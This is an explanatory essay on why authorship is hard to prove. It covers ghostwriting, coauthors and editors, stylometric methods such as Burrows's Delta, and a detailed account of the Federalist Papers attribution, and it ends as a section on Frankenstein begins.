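# Why it is hard to prove that a particular person wrote a text: coauthors, editors, translators, ghostwriters and plagiarists

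## What it means to write a text, and what can serve as proof

Authorship analysis means working out who wrote a text. Scholars have done it since the library of Alexandria, and courts, universities and literary editors do it now, usually because a text has no name on it or because somebody doubts the name it has. They use external evidence, such as drafts, letters, contracts, file data and testimony, and internal evidence, which comes from the wording of the text. Neither kind of evidence can prove anything until someone decides what "wrote" means, which is difficult even for an ordinary commercial novel.

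*Nineteen Steps*, a novel about the 1943 disaster at an air-raid shelter in London's Bethnal Green underground station, came out in 2023 under the name of the actor Millie Bobby Brown, whose grandmother survived the disaster. The novelist Kathleen McGurl described her part in a blog post quoted in The Conversation's *Millie Bobby Brown's debut novel is a bestseller*. Brown and her family sent her research and ideas, they had a couple of video calls, and then McGurl "knuckled down and wrote the first draft". The Saturday Evening Post's *Is Ghostwriting Ethical?* (2025) calls McGurl the ghostwriter and reports that only Brown's name was on the cover. But Publishers Weekly's *Nineteen Steps*, a listing for the American edition, credits Brown "with Kathleen McGun", misspelling McGurl's name. So McGurl could be classed as a ghostwriter or as something close to a coauthor for the same work, depending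 on whether one goes by the cover or the trade listing.

Other people usually shape such a book too. A publisher's editor may cut scenes, reorder chapters or rewrite sentences. If the book is translated, the translator chooses every word its new readers see, but the name on the cover stays the same.

The simplest definition of an author, the person who wrote the words down, fails even in simple cases. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that Dostoevsky dictated some of his novels and is still their author, and that copying out the Bible does not make someone its author. In *Attributing Authorship* (2002), the literary scholar Harold Love held that most literary creation is "to a greater or lesser degree co-operative", and asked how responsibility for particular aspects of a text is divided among the people involved. Tim Grant's *The Idea of Progress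 in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) sets out the four functions of authorship that Love distinguished.

Precursory authorship is supplying sources, whether or not the later text quotes them, as Brown's family did with the research they compiled. Executive authorship is putting words together into phrases and sentences, as McGurl did for the first draft. Revisionary authorship is editing, heavy or light, such as when an editor rewrites a weak ending. Declarative authorship is signing the text off as one's own, as Brown did, and as a minister does with a letter that an official drafted. One person can perform all four, or several people can share any of them. Grant, a forensic linguist at Aston University, adds that many people may truthfully declare the same text to be theirs.

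### Four claims

In disputes about authorship, people often confuse four claims: that this person wrote the text, that this person wrote it alone, that some human wrote it, and that no machine wrote it.

If "wrote" means "composed the words", then on McGurl's account of *Nineteen Steps*, a human wrote the first draft, but that human was not Brown. It can be true that McGurl wrote the novel but false that she wrote it alone, since a first draft implies later ones, which other people had the chance to change. If, hypothetically, someone at the publisher had put the last chapter through a language model and printed the smoother version, McGurl would still have written the book in the ordinary sense, and humans would still have composed nearly all of it, but "no machine wrote it" would be false.

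These claims also need different proof. One good witness or one convincing draft may be enough to show that a person composed at least part of a text. Showing that she wrote the whole text alone requires ruling out everyone else who had access to it, and help she never received leaves no record. It is just as hard to document that no machine was used, which matters for the marks used since 2025 to certify that books were written by humans. Even that proof would not show who wrote the text, since an essay that a student got from a friend may be entirely human work.

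"No machine wrote it" is also vague in borderline cases, because software corrects the spelling of nearly everything. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades changes to an existing text from F0 (none) through corrected spelling (F1), corrected grammar (F2) and local polishing of style (F3) to restructuring that alters the arrangement of ideas (F4). Two honest people could both declare a text free of machine writing even if one stopped at F1 and the other at F3. The same grades would fit a human editor's changes, so they are also relevant to how much help a person can have and still have written something "alone".

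### What each kind of evidence records

Everyone starts from the name on the work, which has legal weight under Article 15 of the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty. If a person's name appears on a work "in the usual manner", courts regard that person as its author "in the absence of proof to the contrary". A pseudonym is enough if it leaves no doubt about who is behind it. If a work is anonymous, the publisher named on it represents the author until the author comes forward. The rule lets authors sue over infringement without first proving that they wrote the work, and leaves the burden of proof with the challenger. But the name is only a declaration of authorship, so a court that relies on the presumption has not established who composed the text.

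Testimony about how a text came about is limited to what people are willing to say, and they usually have a stake in the answer. A ghostwriter may want credit, or may have promised silence for a fee. Loose wording also makes testimony harder to interpret. TODAY reported on why Brown decided to "put pen to paper" about her grandmother's stories, and a reader who took the phrase literally would get a different history from the one in McGurl's post. The accounts are compatible if the phrase only meant getting the stories into print.

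Drafts record the order in which words were written, and the handwriting often shows who held the pen, though that person may have been taking dictation. Physical evidence can settle a narrow question. Grant recounts the case of Paul Dandy, whom an English court acquitted in 1987 after he had spent eight months on remand in solitary confinement. A technique that reveals the dents writing leaves in paper showed, without any need to study how he talked, that a one-line admission had been added to his otherwise innocuous police statement after the rest was written.

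A digital file can record the dates on which someone created and last saved it, the account name and the software version. These data come from one machine, and its user can change the clock and the account name. Technology can still set an earliest possible date for a document. Jiménez, in a review of Love's *Attributing Authorship*, mentions the FBI's collection of "dated examples of word-processor fonts". A letter in a font that did not exist on the letter's stated date is a fake, however well the forger imitated the style.

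The wording of a text can sometimes contradict sworn testimony about who wrote it. Britain hanged Derek Bentley in 1953 after a trial in which police officers swore that his confession was his own unprompted account. Four decades later, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard noticed that the statement had "I then" where most people say "then I". A collection of 1.5 million words of spoken English confirmed that the general population preferred "then I", while "I then" was typical of police language. Coulthard's analysis supported the appeal that succeeded in 1998. It contradicted the officers' testimony by showing that the statement could not be Bentley's words verbatim, though it did not identify the writer.

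Scholars have traditionally trusted external evidence more than internal evidence. According to Love, whom Jiménez quotes, the balance has shifted back towards internal evidence since the 1960s, partly because new external evidence seldom turns up and partly because methods of analysing wording have improved. Love also cites a nineteenth-century judge who compared circumstantial evidence to a rope, which holds when a strand or two breaks, rather than a chain, which fails when its weakest link does. The comparison is right as long as the pieces of evidence are independent. A statement, a contract and a set of drafts count as one piece of evidence if they all come from the same person and that person has a stake in the outcome.

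### Counting small words

Stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing styles, depends on writers being able to say the same thing in different ways. In the survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026), Haining Wang borrows an example from the scholar David Hoover, in which "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" and "We could not find the right care-giver for her" mean nearly the same thing. Writers who face such choices thousands of times develop preferences.

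The preferences stylometrists most like to count are for function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "upon". These words are frequent, so even a short text contains many of them, and they depend far less on the subject than nouns do. Writers mostly do not choose them consciously, which makes them hard to fake. Writers are poor judges of their own habits. Love tells of a newspaper editorialist who, once he had forgotten the subject of an unsigned piece, could recognize it as his own only by its semicolons, because he was the only one of three colleagues who used them freely.

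The idea has good experimental support. In a study that Wang reports, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts in three genres on fixed topics. For each pair of students, the researchers used a classifier to determine which of the two had written a given text, with topic and genre matched. The classifier was right 81.5% of the time using 60 function words, and 88.1% using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

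That task was attribution, which means choosing the most likely writer from a list. Verification means deciding whether a particular person wrote a text, when the true writer may not be among the people compared. Grant calls verification structurally harder. Unlike attribution, which needs only a ranking, it needs a threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as one person's, and no principled threshold exists. In criminal cases, the police supply the list of suspects and are responsible for its completeness, so the linguist can limit the conclusion to saying that the evidence is stronger for one suspect than for the others on the list. The number of candidates also affects accuracy. Wang cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from near 100% with two candidates to 46% with 10,000.

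### Burrows's Delta

The best-known measure for attribution is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows of the University of Newcastle in Australia published in 2002. Burrows's definition, which *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* quotes, takes a set of common words, finds how far apart two texts' z-scores lie on each word, and averages those gaps regardless of sign. A z-score expresses a frequency as a distance from the average, in units of the usual spread. Write $f_i(T)$ for the frequency of word $i$ in text $T$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of that word's frequency across a reference collection by many writers. For $n$ words, a disputed text $T$ and a candidate writer $A$:

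$$z_i(T)=\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(T,A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,z_i(T)-z_i(A)\,\right|$$

The analyst calculates Delta for every candidate, and the candidate with the lowest value is the likeliest writer, as lecture slides from the German research group Webis explain. (In *Outliers or Key Profiles?* (2016) the differences are summed and not averaged, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

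This toy example shows the arithmetic with three words and two writers. The frequencies are invented and given per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (0.5) | 70 (1.0) | 55 (−0.5) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 32 (0.4) | 35 (1.0) | 25 (−1.0) |
| upon | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 (1.0) | 3 (1.5) | 0.5 (−1.0) |

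For writer A the three differences are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so Delta is 1.6 ÷ 3, or about 0.53. For writer B they are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, so Delta is 4.4 ÷ 3, or about 1.47. The disputed text is much closer to A's writing. The z-scores keep "the" from outweighing the other words. The disputed text and writer A differ by five occurrences on "the" and by only half an occurrence on "upon", but each gap is half a standard deviation, so the two count equally. A real comparison uses dozens or hundreds of different words.

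If we add a writer C, whom nobody thought to include, with frequencies of 64, 32 and 2.4, C's Delta is about 0.07, far below A's. Without C on the list, the calculation would have pointed to A, and the analyst could not have told from the figure of 0.53 that a closer candidate was missing. Delta is a method for the attribution question, but people often quote its results as if they answered the other one.

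### What the comparison takes for granted

Delta and its relatives depend on conditions that real disputes often fail to meet.

Identifying an author by style requires enough text. Samuel Johnson thought that everyone has a distinctive style, but that "a man must write a great deal to make his style obviously discernible". Grant cites work suggesting that standard methods perform poorly on texts shorter than 500 words. The criminal texts that the German federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words.

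The known samples and the disputed text should also be of the same kind. Wang describes an experiment in which 21 American undergraduates each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier trained on five topics and tested on the sixth identified the right student 94% of the time, compared with 82% across genres. For nine writers who worked in both classical and vernacular Chinese, methods that did well within either form dropped to near chance when trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones. The time between texts matters as well. In a study of six nineteenth-century French novelists, the average probability that a classifier gave to the true author fell from 0.949 for books published within a year of each other to 0.811 for books published fifteen years apart.

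The samples must be each writer's own work, and with ghostwriting they may not be. If an analyst used *Nineteen Steps* as a sample of Brown's prose, then on McGurl's account the resulting profile would largely describe McGurl. If McGurl then ghostwrote a second novel for Brown, the two books would match, and the analyst would conclude that Brown wrote both. Further counting would not reveal the error, so someone has to show from external evidence that the samples are genuine.

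Last, the method assumes a single writer per text. Grant's *Approaching questions in forensic authorship analysis* treats "How many people wrote the text?" as a separate question, and it later arose in the Yukos case. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay 50 billion dollars to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the award, partly with a stylometric analysis by the linguist Carole Chaski, who concluded that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written more than half of its sections. Grant and Coulthard, whose criticism the former owners relied on, replied that each section of such a document probably had several writers, so assigning it to one made no sense. In 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal largely agreed. It assumed that Valasek had done drafting work (executive authorship, in Love's terms) and held that this did not matter, because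 the arbitrators had taken responsibility for his drafts (declarative authorship).

It is even harder to tell where one writer stops and another begins within a text. In the early 1990s British and Irish defence lawyers used a charting method called CUSUM, which plotted sentence length against the number of short words and supposedly showed where a second writer had broken in. It helped persuade the Court of Appeal in London that one conviction was wrongful. Between 1992 and 1994 five academic studies found the method seriously flawed, and critics showed that the graph was easy to manipulate. By 1998 English prosecutors had been told to avoid any linguistic evidence of authorship.

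### Where the method stands now

Newer systems learn their own representation of a writer from large collections of text, without a fixed list of words. They are powerful, but Wang's survey gives reasons to be careful about what they have learned. Some of the best results come from fan fiction, where one system reached an AUC of 0.99 on writers it had not been trained on. (AUC is the chance that a system scores a random pair of texts by the same writer above a random pair by different writers; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On a 2026 benchmark covering ten languages and 66 genres, the best of 50 models placed the true author among its top five guesses about 26% of the time.

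Much of the gap has to do with subject matter. In an experiment on the discussion site Reddit, a model scored 0.79 at telling writers apart when the pairs of texts by different writers could come from anywhere, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, because it had been relying on topic. Even function words can vary with topic. In a Greek newspaper corpus with two authors, four of ten common function words did so significantly. But writers also differ in ways that don't depend on topic. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that did not vary with topic, a classifier could no longer tell culture articles from politics articles, but its success rate at telling the two authors apart fell only from 96% to 93%.

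Wang concludes that no feature identifies writers independently of topic. A method's success depends on the feature and on how the analyst encodes, scores and tests it, so a success rate from one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another. Grant similarly wants forensic linguists to test their methods on texts like those in the case at hand, and to report results that weigh two rival hypotheses. A likelihood ratio does this by stating how many times more probable the evidence is if one person wrote the text than if another did. Grant also wants experts to be able to explain what one writer does that another does not. In a 2013 English case over a disputed will, an expert who relied on a heavily computational analysis could not give the court that explanation, and the judge set the evidence aside.

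## Coauthors: the Federalist Papers

The best-known authorship dispute studied with likelihood ratios concerns the Federalist Papers, 85 essays urging the people of New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published them in 1787 and 1788 under the pen name Publius. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written the same twelve essays. Historians argued over them for more than a century, until two statisticians, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, counted small words in the essays and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

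### Three writers, one pen name

Rakove and Sheehan's *Introduction* (2020) traces the uncertainty to the convention of the time, when most political polemics in newspapers appeared under pseudonyms. The three men also kept their authorship secret. According to CSAC's *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), a history from the University of Wisconsin, Madison used cipher at least twice when writing about his part, and none of the three identified all the writers until after New York had ratified. Most letter writers who guessed named Hamilton, but one of Thomas Jefferson's correspondents assured him that Madison was the real author of both volumes.

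Madison later described how they worked. Nobody assigned subjects in advance, and each man wrote when his other duties allowed. The printer kept space open for four essays a week, and often set the beginning of an essay in type while its writer was still composing the end. At first Hamilton and Madison showed each other their essays before publication. They stopped because they had no time and because neither wanted to endorse all of the other's political views. On this account, most of the later essays had one writer and no reviser, which the statistical work also assumes, but the account comes from one of the two rival claimants.

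### Two sets of lists

In July 1804, the day before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr, Hamilton left a slip of paper at the office of his friend Egbert Benson. Lodge (1904) prints the text in *Hamilton & the Federalist*. The slip credited Jay with Nos. 2 to 5 and 54, Madison with Nos. 10, 14 and 37 to 48, Madison and Hamilton jointly with Nos. 18 to 20, and Hamilton with all the others. Benson copied it and deposited the original in a New York library, from which someone later stole it.

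Madison's claims reached the public in 1817, and in 1818 the publisher Jacob Gideon printed a list taken from notes in Madison's copy. The list attributed Nos. 49 to 58, 62 and 63, the twelve disputed essays, to Madison. In a statement reproduced in *The "Federalist"*, Madison vouched for the list "with a perfect knowledge of its accuracy as it relates to myself". *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) suggests that Hamilton and Madison were slow to claim their essays because some of them argued against positions the two men took later.

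Hamilton's slip of paper certainly contains one mistake. It credits Jay with No. 54 instead of No. 64, but a draft of No. 64 in Jay's handwriting was found among his papers. Neither side could produce such a draft for any of the twelve disputed essays, so historians had to decide whose memory to trust.

Lodge, who edited Hamilton's works, judged the two men's lists by counting errors. He found two in the lists that came from Hamilton and twelve in the four that came from Madison, and concluded that Hamilton's authority was six times as good. The ratio means little because most of Hamilton's lists repeat one another, while Madison's differ, so Lodge was partly counting how often each man had been asked to reconstruct his list from memory. The list Madison prepared for Gideon has none of the earlier errors. Mosteller and Wallace also point out that Madison made it paper by paper and could check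 it in print, without the pressure of an impending duel like Hamilton's.

Other people's lists were no more reliable. George Washington's, written in 1798 or 1799, gives eleven of the twelve to Hamilton and the other, No. 54, to Jay. It also wrongly credits Jay with No. 1, which Hamilton wrote. Jefferson left two lists that contradict each other. The one in his own copy of the essays agrees with one of Madison's lists, and the one he gave to a friend agrees with Hamilton's slip. The Library of Congress still holds Jefferson's and Madison's copies, according to its *The Founders’ Footnotes*. Washington and Jefferson had not watched anyone write the essays, so their lists could only repeat what the claimants or their friends had told them.

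One writer proposed that Hamilton's "37 to 48" was a slip of the pen. If Hamilton meant 58, the mistake would explain the dispute over ten of the twelve essays, though not over Nos. 62 and 63. Arguments from content were also inconclusive. No. 49 praises Jefferson, which seemed to point to Madison, but Lodge objected that Hamilton had no quarrel with Jefferson in 1788. Lodge thought the differences in style were too slight to support a safe conclusion. He attributed Nos. 62 and 63 to Hamilton and remained unsure about the other ten. In 1944 the historian Douglass Adair examined the same sort of evidence and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

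### Choosing the words

Hamilton's and Madison's styles are hard to tell apart, as Lodge said. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague, Frederick Williams, measured sentence lengths in the undisputed essays and found an average of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. The project resumed when Adair told Mosteller and Wallace that Hamilton wrote "while" where Madison wrote "whilst". These words distinguish the two men well, but an essay may contain neither.

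So the statisticians looked for more words whose frequency does not depend on the subject. "War" was useless, because its rate in either man's writing ran from zero to 14 or more per thousand words depending on the topic. They took 90 function words from an existing frequency list, without checking whether Hamilton and Madison used them differently, and added words that did separate the two men in samples of their known writing. After removing overlaps they had 165 words, which they cut to 30 for the final calculation. The 30 include very common words, such as "of", "to", "by" and "there", and rare markers, such as "whilst" for Madison and "enough" for Hamilton. Cook (2025), in *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*, notes that they used a computer for the statistics but had no electronic text to count from, so they cut up a printed copy.

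### Rates in known texts

For comparison, they had about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, taken from the undisputed essays and other political writing. The Madison text included a long paper on neutral trade, which they cut into twenty pieces of about 2,000 words each.

The best single word for telling Hamilton from Madison was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000. Most of the other words differ much less. "Also" occurs 26 times in the Hamilton sample and 80 times in the Madison sample, or 0.28 and 0.70 times per thousand words.

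Such figures exaggerate the difference. If an analyst searches thousands of words and keeps those whose rates differ most, some will be there by luck, and their rates will be closer together in new text. To correct for this, Mosteller and Wallace used the 90 words they had not selected for their power to discriminate. They estimated from these how far Hamilton's and Madison's rates usually differ, and moved each observed pair of rates towards that norm. The rates for "also" became 0.31 and 0.67.

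### From counts to odds

The rest of the calculation turns a word count into a likelihood ratio. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it is equally likely to happen at any point. If a writer uses a word at rate $\mu$ per thousand, and an essay is $w$ thousand words long, the expected count is $\lambda = w\mu$, and the probability of finding the word exactly $x$ times is

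$$P(x)=\frac{\lambda^{x}e^{-\lambda}}{x!}$$

In an essay of 2,000 words, Hamilton would be expected to use "upon" 6 times, so the probability that he never uses it is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025. Madison would be expected to use it a third of a time, so the probability that he never uses it is $e^{-1/3}$, or about 0.72. The absence of "upon" is therefore about 290 times more probable if Madison wrote the essay. This ratio is sensitive to the rates, and would be about 400 if Hamilton used the word 3.2 times per thousand words and Madison 0.2 times.

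The ratio is even more sensitive to the count of "upon". Each occurrence multiplies the odds in Hamilton's favour by 18, because he used the word 18 times as often as Madison. A single "upon", which an editor might have added, would cut the ratio from 290 to 16, and two would leave the odds roughly even.

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the final odds on who wrote the essay equal the initial odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who initially thought the two men equally likely would end at 290 to 1 for Madison, but someone who put the odds at 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton because of Hamilton's slip would still favour Hamilton, by about 3.5 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace concentrated on the likelihood ratio, hoping to make it so large that the initial odds would hardly matter.

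### Why a heavier tail lowers the odds

The Poisson model assumes that a writer uses a given word at the same rate from one essay to the next. To test this, Mosteller and Wallace divided a collection of the essays into 247 blocks of about 200 words. The model fitted Hamilton's use of "an" and "any" well, but it failed for "his" and "may", which were missing from some stretches and bunched together in others.

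Suppose Hamilton used "upon" 1.5 times per thousand words in half of his essays and 4.5 times in the other half, so that his average was still 3. The probability of finding none in 2,000 words would then be the average of $e^{-3}$ and $e^{-9}$, about 0.025, which is ten times the probability under a constant rate. The likelihood ratio would fall from 290 to about 29.

Mosteller and Wallace preferred the negative binomial model, which lets a word's rate vary smoothly between essays instead of taking only two values. It gives more probability than the Poisson model does to unusually high counts and to essays where the word does not appear. In No. 39, an undisputed Madison essay, the word "according" alone gave odds of about 14,000 to 1 for Madison under the Poisson model and about 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. In an essay that Hamilton published elsewhere under the name Pacificus, the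 choice of model changed the total odds by a factor of 22,000. The choice of prior assumptions, which critics of Bayesian methods usually attack, mattered far less.

### The published odds

If the words are independent of one another, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. The figures below are Mosteller and Wallace's totals over the 30 words, under the negative binomial model and one of their six sets of prior assumptions. The last column converts the logarithms to odds, assuming even initial odds.

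| Essay | Natural log of the odds for Madison | Odds for Madison, before corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 13.2 | 540,000 to 1 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 1.6 million to 1 |
| 51 | 21.9 | 3.2 billion to 1 |
| 52 | 16.0 | 8.9 million to 1 |
| 53 | 15.8 | 7.3 million to 1 |
| 54 | 14.3 | 1.6 million to 1 |
| 55 | 5.8 | 330 to 1 |
| 56 | 8.7 | 6,000 to 1 |
| 57 | 16.7 | 18 million to 1 |
| 58 | 18.0 | 66 million to 1 |
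| 62 | 16.5 | 15 million to 1 |
| 63 | 18.5 | 110 million to 1 |

Mosteller and Wallace then reduced these odds. Their shortcuts in estimating the rates had inflated the logarithms of the odds by about 15%, and the words don't occur quite independently of one another, which called for a further cut of about 9%. That leaves No. 55 at 80 to 1 and No. 56 at 800 to 1. The odds for the other papers remain far higher, with the next weakest, No. 49, at about 27,000 to 1. No. 55 is weak because it contains few of the marker words and its common words favor neither Hamilton nor Madison.

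They did not take even the reduced figures literally. The model leaves out what they called "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the calculation or a history of composition that nobody had imagined. They wrote that once a reader allows for these, even odds of thousands to one may be somewhat extreme. This is sensible, because if there is one chance in a thousand that such an event spoiled the study, odds of a billion to one should be treated as no more than about a thousand to one.

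Mosteller and Wallace took their word counts mostly from the first book edition of 1788, which Hamilton had prepared. They received a list of its differences from the newspaper text too late to use it. The newspaper version of No. 58 contains an "upon" that the book lacks, and restoring it cuts the odds in favor of Madison by a factor of about sixteen. The odds remain in the millions, but in a closer case one editorial change could have reversed the answer.

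### How well the result has held up

The main study put all 98 texts of known authorship on the correct side, but this was an easier test than new texts would have been, because the same texts had supplied the words and the rates. Mosteller and Wallace also ran a simpler study, in which they chose and weighted 20 words using about half of the known texts and tested them on the rest. On the new texts, the gap between the two men's average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, but every text still fell on the correct side. Ten of the twelve disputed essays clearly looked like Madison's in this study, and No. 56 leaned that way. No. 55 fell slightly on Hamilton's side, with a margin of error that ran from odds of 18 to 1 for Madison to 1,100 to 1 for Hamilton.

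Joseph Rudman of Carnegie Mellon University has been the sharpest critic. Rudman (2012) objects that Mosteller and Wallace took samples of both men's writing from outside the Federalist, and that some of the outside texts assigned to Madison have since proved not to be his. He also objects that neither their study nor the more than 90 that followed it used proper control texts, and argues that many of the twelve essays, perhaps all, were collaborations.

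Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, met the objection about outside texts by training their classifiers only on the 65 Federalist essays that are undisputedly Hamilton's or Madison's. They tested each method by holding out each known essay in turn and identifying its writer from the others. Their best method, which condensed the counts of 145 words from Mosteller and Wallace's lists into five underlying patterns, got all 65 right and gave all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The same type of classifier got 17 of the 65 wrong when it used representations from GPT-4 that had not been tuned for the task. Jeong and Rockova explain that such representations mainly encode meaning, so those for "upon" and "on" are very similar, although the choice between the two words distinguishes Hamilton from Madison.

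A few analyses have reached different conclusions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) grouped the essays by resemblance, and its largest group contained 43 essays known to be Hamilton's along with Nos. 55 and 62. This is consistent with the weak evidence Mosteller and Wallace reported for No. 55, but it contradicts their result for No. 62. Because the method groups essays by general resemblance, rather than by the features that distinguish the two writers, it may also pick up shared subject matter. Its grouping is therefore weaker evidence that Hamilton wrote No. 62 than the word counts are that Madison did.

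### What made the case easy

Documents had narrowed the candidates to Hamilton and Madison before anyone counted words. Like Delta, the method cannot reveal that the true writer is missing from the candidates. This matters for No. 54, because Hamilton's list attributed that essay to Jay. External evidence resolves this, since Jay claimed only five essays and No. 54 was not one of them.

Researchers also had plenty of text to compare. The disputed essays run from about 1,100 to 3,000 words, many times the length of a typical threatening letter, and each candidate had left around 100,000 words of political prose. Much of that prose came from the same series, written in the same months for the same readers, and few authorship cases offer samples so similar to the disputed text.

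The third advantage was the assumption that each essay had one writer. Mosteller and Wallace reported that "everyone worries" whether Hamilton wrote the disputed essays and Madison then heavily revised them. They thought this unlikely, because Madison would have had to change an enormous number of small words to bring their rates so close to his own. Madison's account of the rush to print also makes it less likely. These arguments are good against light revision and against the idea that Hamilton wrote most of an essay. They are weaker against the possibility that Madison composed an essay from Hamilton's notes, because Madison would then have chosen the small words himself. In Love's terms, the word counts are evidence about executive authorship but give little evidence about who supplied the ideas.

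### Essays 18 to 20

That is probably what happened with the three essays listed as joint on Hamilton's slip, which survey earlier confederacies from ancient Greece to the Netherlands. In a note to No. 18 in Gideon's edition, which Lodge quotes, Madison wrote that Hamilton had begun a briefer treatment of the subject, but left what he had prepared with Madison when it emerged that Madison was working on it with fuller materials. The essays then went to press "from the pen of the latter", meaning Madison. So the two men's accounts may not conflict. Hamilton could fairly call the essays joint because he had contributed material, while Madison, who had composed the final text, claimed them as his own in some earlier lists.

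The word counts fit this account for two of the three papers. Mosteller and Wallace's uncorrected odds in favour of Madison were about 60,000 to 1 for No. 18 and 180,000 to 1 for No. 19, and they concluded that he had written most of both. For No. 20 the odds were only about 100 to 1. That paper is only 1,400 words long, and Madison's notes suggest that he took much of it from Sir William Temple, a seventeenth-century English diplomat who wrote about the Netherlands, or from another author, Felice. The words that look unlike Madison's may be Temple's rather than Hamilton's.

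Their simpler study gives two probabilities for each essay: that Hamilton would write something that looked at least this much like Madison, and that Madison would write something that looked at least this much like Hamilton. For No. 20 these are about 2% and 1.5%, so the essay would be unusual for either man. No. 55 is similar, at about 4% and 0.7%. A text that suits neither candidate may be a mixture, contain a third person's words, or be an untypical piece by one of them, and a score for the whole essay cannot show which explanation is right.

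Later studies have not improved much on this. *Authorship Analysis based on Data Compression* (2014) compared the essays by how well the patterns in one could compress another, and placed Nos. 18 to 20 between Hamilton's work and Madison's. This would be expected if both men wrote them, but also if a two-way comparison handles them badly. When Jeong and Rockova ran eleven representations of the three essays through the same classifier, the estimated probability that Madison wrote No. 19 ranged from 12% to 73%. Which of the three essays looked most like Madison's also varied with the representation.

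### Cutting a mixed text into slices

A single score for a joint essay can mislead. To extend the "upon" example, suppose that Hamilton wrote the first 1,000 words of an essay and Madison the second 1,000, and that "upon" occurs three times, always in Hamilton's half. The essay as a whole favours Hamilton by about 20 to 1, although Madison wrote half of it. When the halves are scored separately, the first favours Hamilton by about 340 to 1 and the second favours Madison by 17 to 1.

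Nobody knows in advance where to divide the text. Rolling analysis avoids the choice by moving a window along the text and attributing each slice in turn. The slices overlap, so a change of writer shows up as a gradual shift. Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, used this method on the anonymous online posts signed "Q" that gave rise to the QAnon conspiracy movement, with windows of 1,000 words that advanced 200 words at a time. They trained a separate classifier on the known writing of each of thirteen candidates and scored every window with all the classifiers.

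One candidate, a social media activist, scored highest for most of the posts. A second activist led in the earliest ones, which suggested that one writer had taken over from another. But the second activist led only when his reference sample included a book he had written. Cafiero and Camps preferred to include the book because, without it, the features that marked his writing were mostly swear words and slurs. Their conclusion depends on the real writer being among the thirteen candidates, and they acknowledge that other people could have contributed occasionally without leaving a visible trace.

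The size of the window limits how precisely the method can locate a change of writer, because a window that spans the change contains both writers' words. A shorter window would be more precise but would contain fewer of the small words on which the attribution depends. A sentence or two by a second writer will go undetected whichever window is used.

Plays suit the technique better than online posts do, because the candidate authors often left several complete plays each. *Henry VIII*, first staged in 1613, is now generally thought to be by William Shakespeare and John Fletcher. In 1850 the scholar James Spedding divided it between them scene by scene, largely by ear and by features of the verse. In *Relative contributions of Shakespeare and Fletcher in Henry VIII* (2020), Petr Plecháč trained classifiers on the most frequent words and verse rhythms in both men's plays, then ran them through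 the text, ignoring scene boundaries. The results largely supported Spedding's division, but suggested that the writer sometimes changed within a scene, as a later scholar, Thomas Merriam, had proposed.

The agreement carries some weight because Spedding used a different kind of evidence, but both men relied on the wording of the play, and no contemporary document records who wrote which part. An altered text can also spoil such work. In 1901 a researcher tried to distinguish Fletcher from another collaborator, Philip Massinger, by Fletcher's fondness for "'em" in place of "them", but used an edition of Massinger whose editor had changed every "'em" to "them".

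### When two writers share every sentence

Slicing a text into windows works only if the collaborators wrote separate stretches. If one drafts and the other rewrites line by line, every window contains both people's writing. Wang notes that joint authorship remains understudied and hard to disentangle.

One of the studies Wang cites concerns Hildegard of Bingen, the twelfth-century abbess and visionary. Hildegard wrote in Latin but never fully mastered its grammar, so she relied on secretaries to correct her Latin. Most of them could make only superficial changes, but she apparently allowed the last, the monk Guibert of Gembloux, to make her style more elegant. In *Collaborative authorship in the twelfth century* (2015), Mike Kestemont, Sara Moens and Jeroen Deploige compared two short visionary texts from Guibert's time as secretary with the letters of Hildegard, Guibert and Bernard of Clairvaux.

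They discussed what they called the synergy hypothesis, that collaboration can produce a style markedly different from that of either collaborator. If so, an analyst who tested such a text against Hildegard's style and then Guibert's might rule out both and look for a third person who never existed. For the two visions, however, the tests clearly favored Guibert, because the secretary had so thoroughly reworked the language of texts that reached their readers as Hildegard's visions. The tests could identify who had shaped the sentences, but not whether the visions had been Hildegard's.

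## Editors: Frankenstein and the stories of Raymond Carver

Kestemont and his colleagues had to infer Guibert's share in Hildegard's visions from the style of the finished Latin. Scholars of *Frankenstein* have better evidence, because much of a draft survives with the handwriting of both Mary and Percy Shelley.

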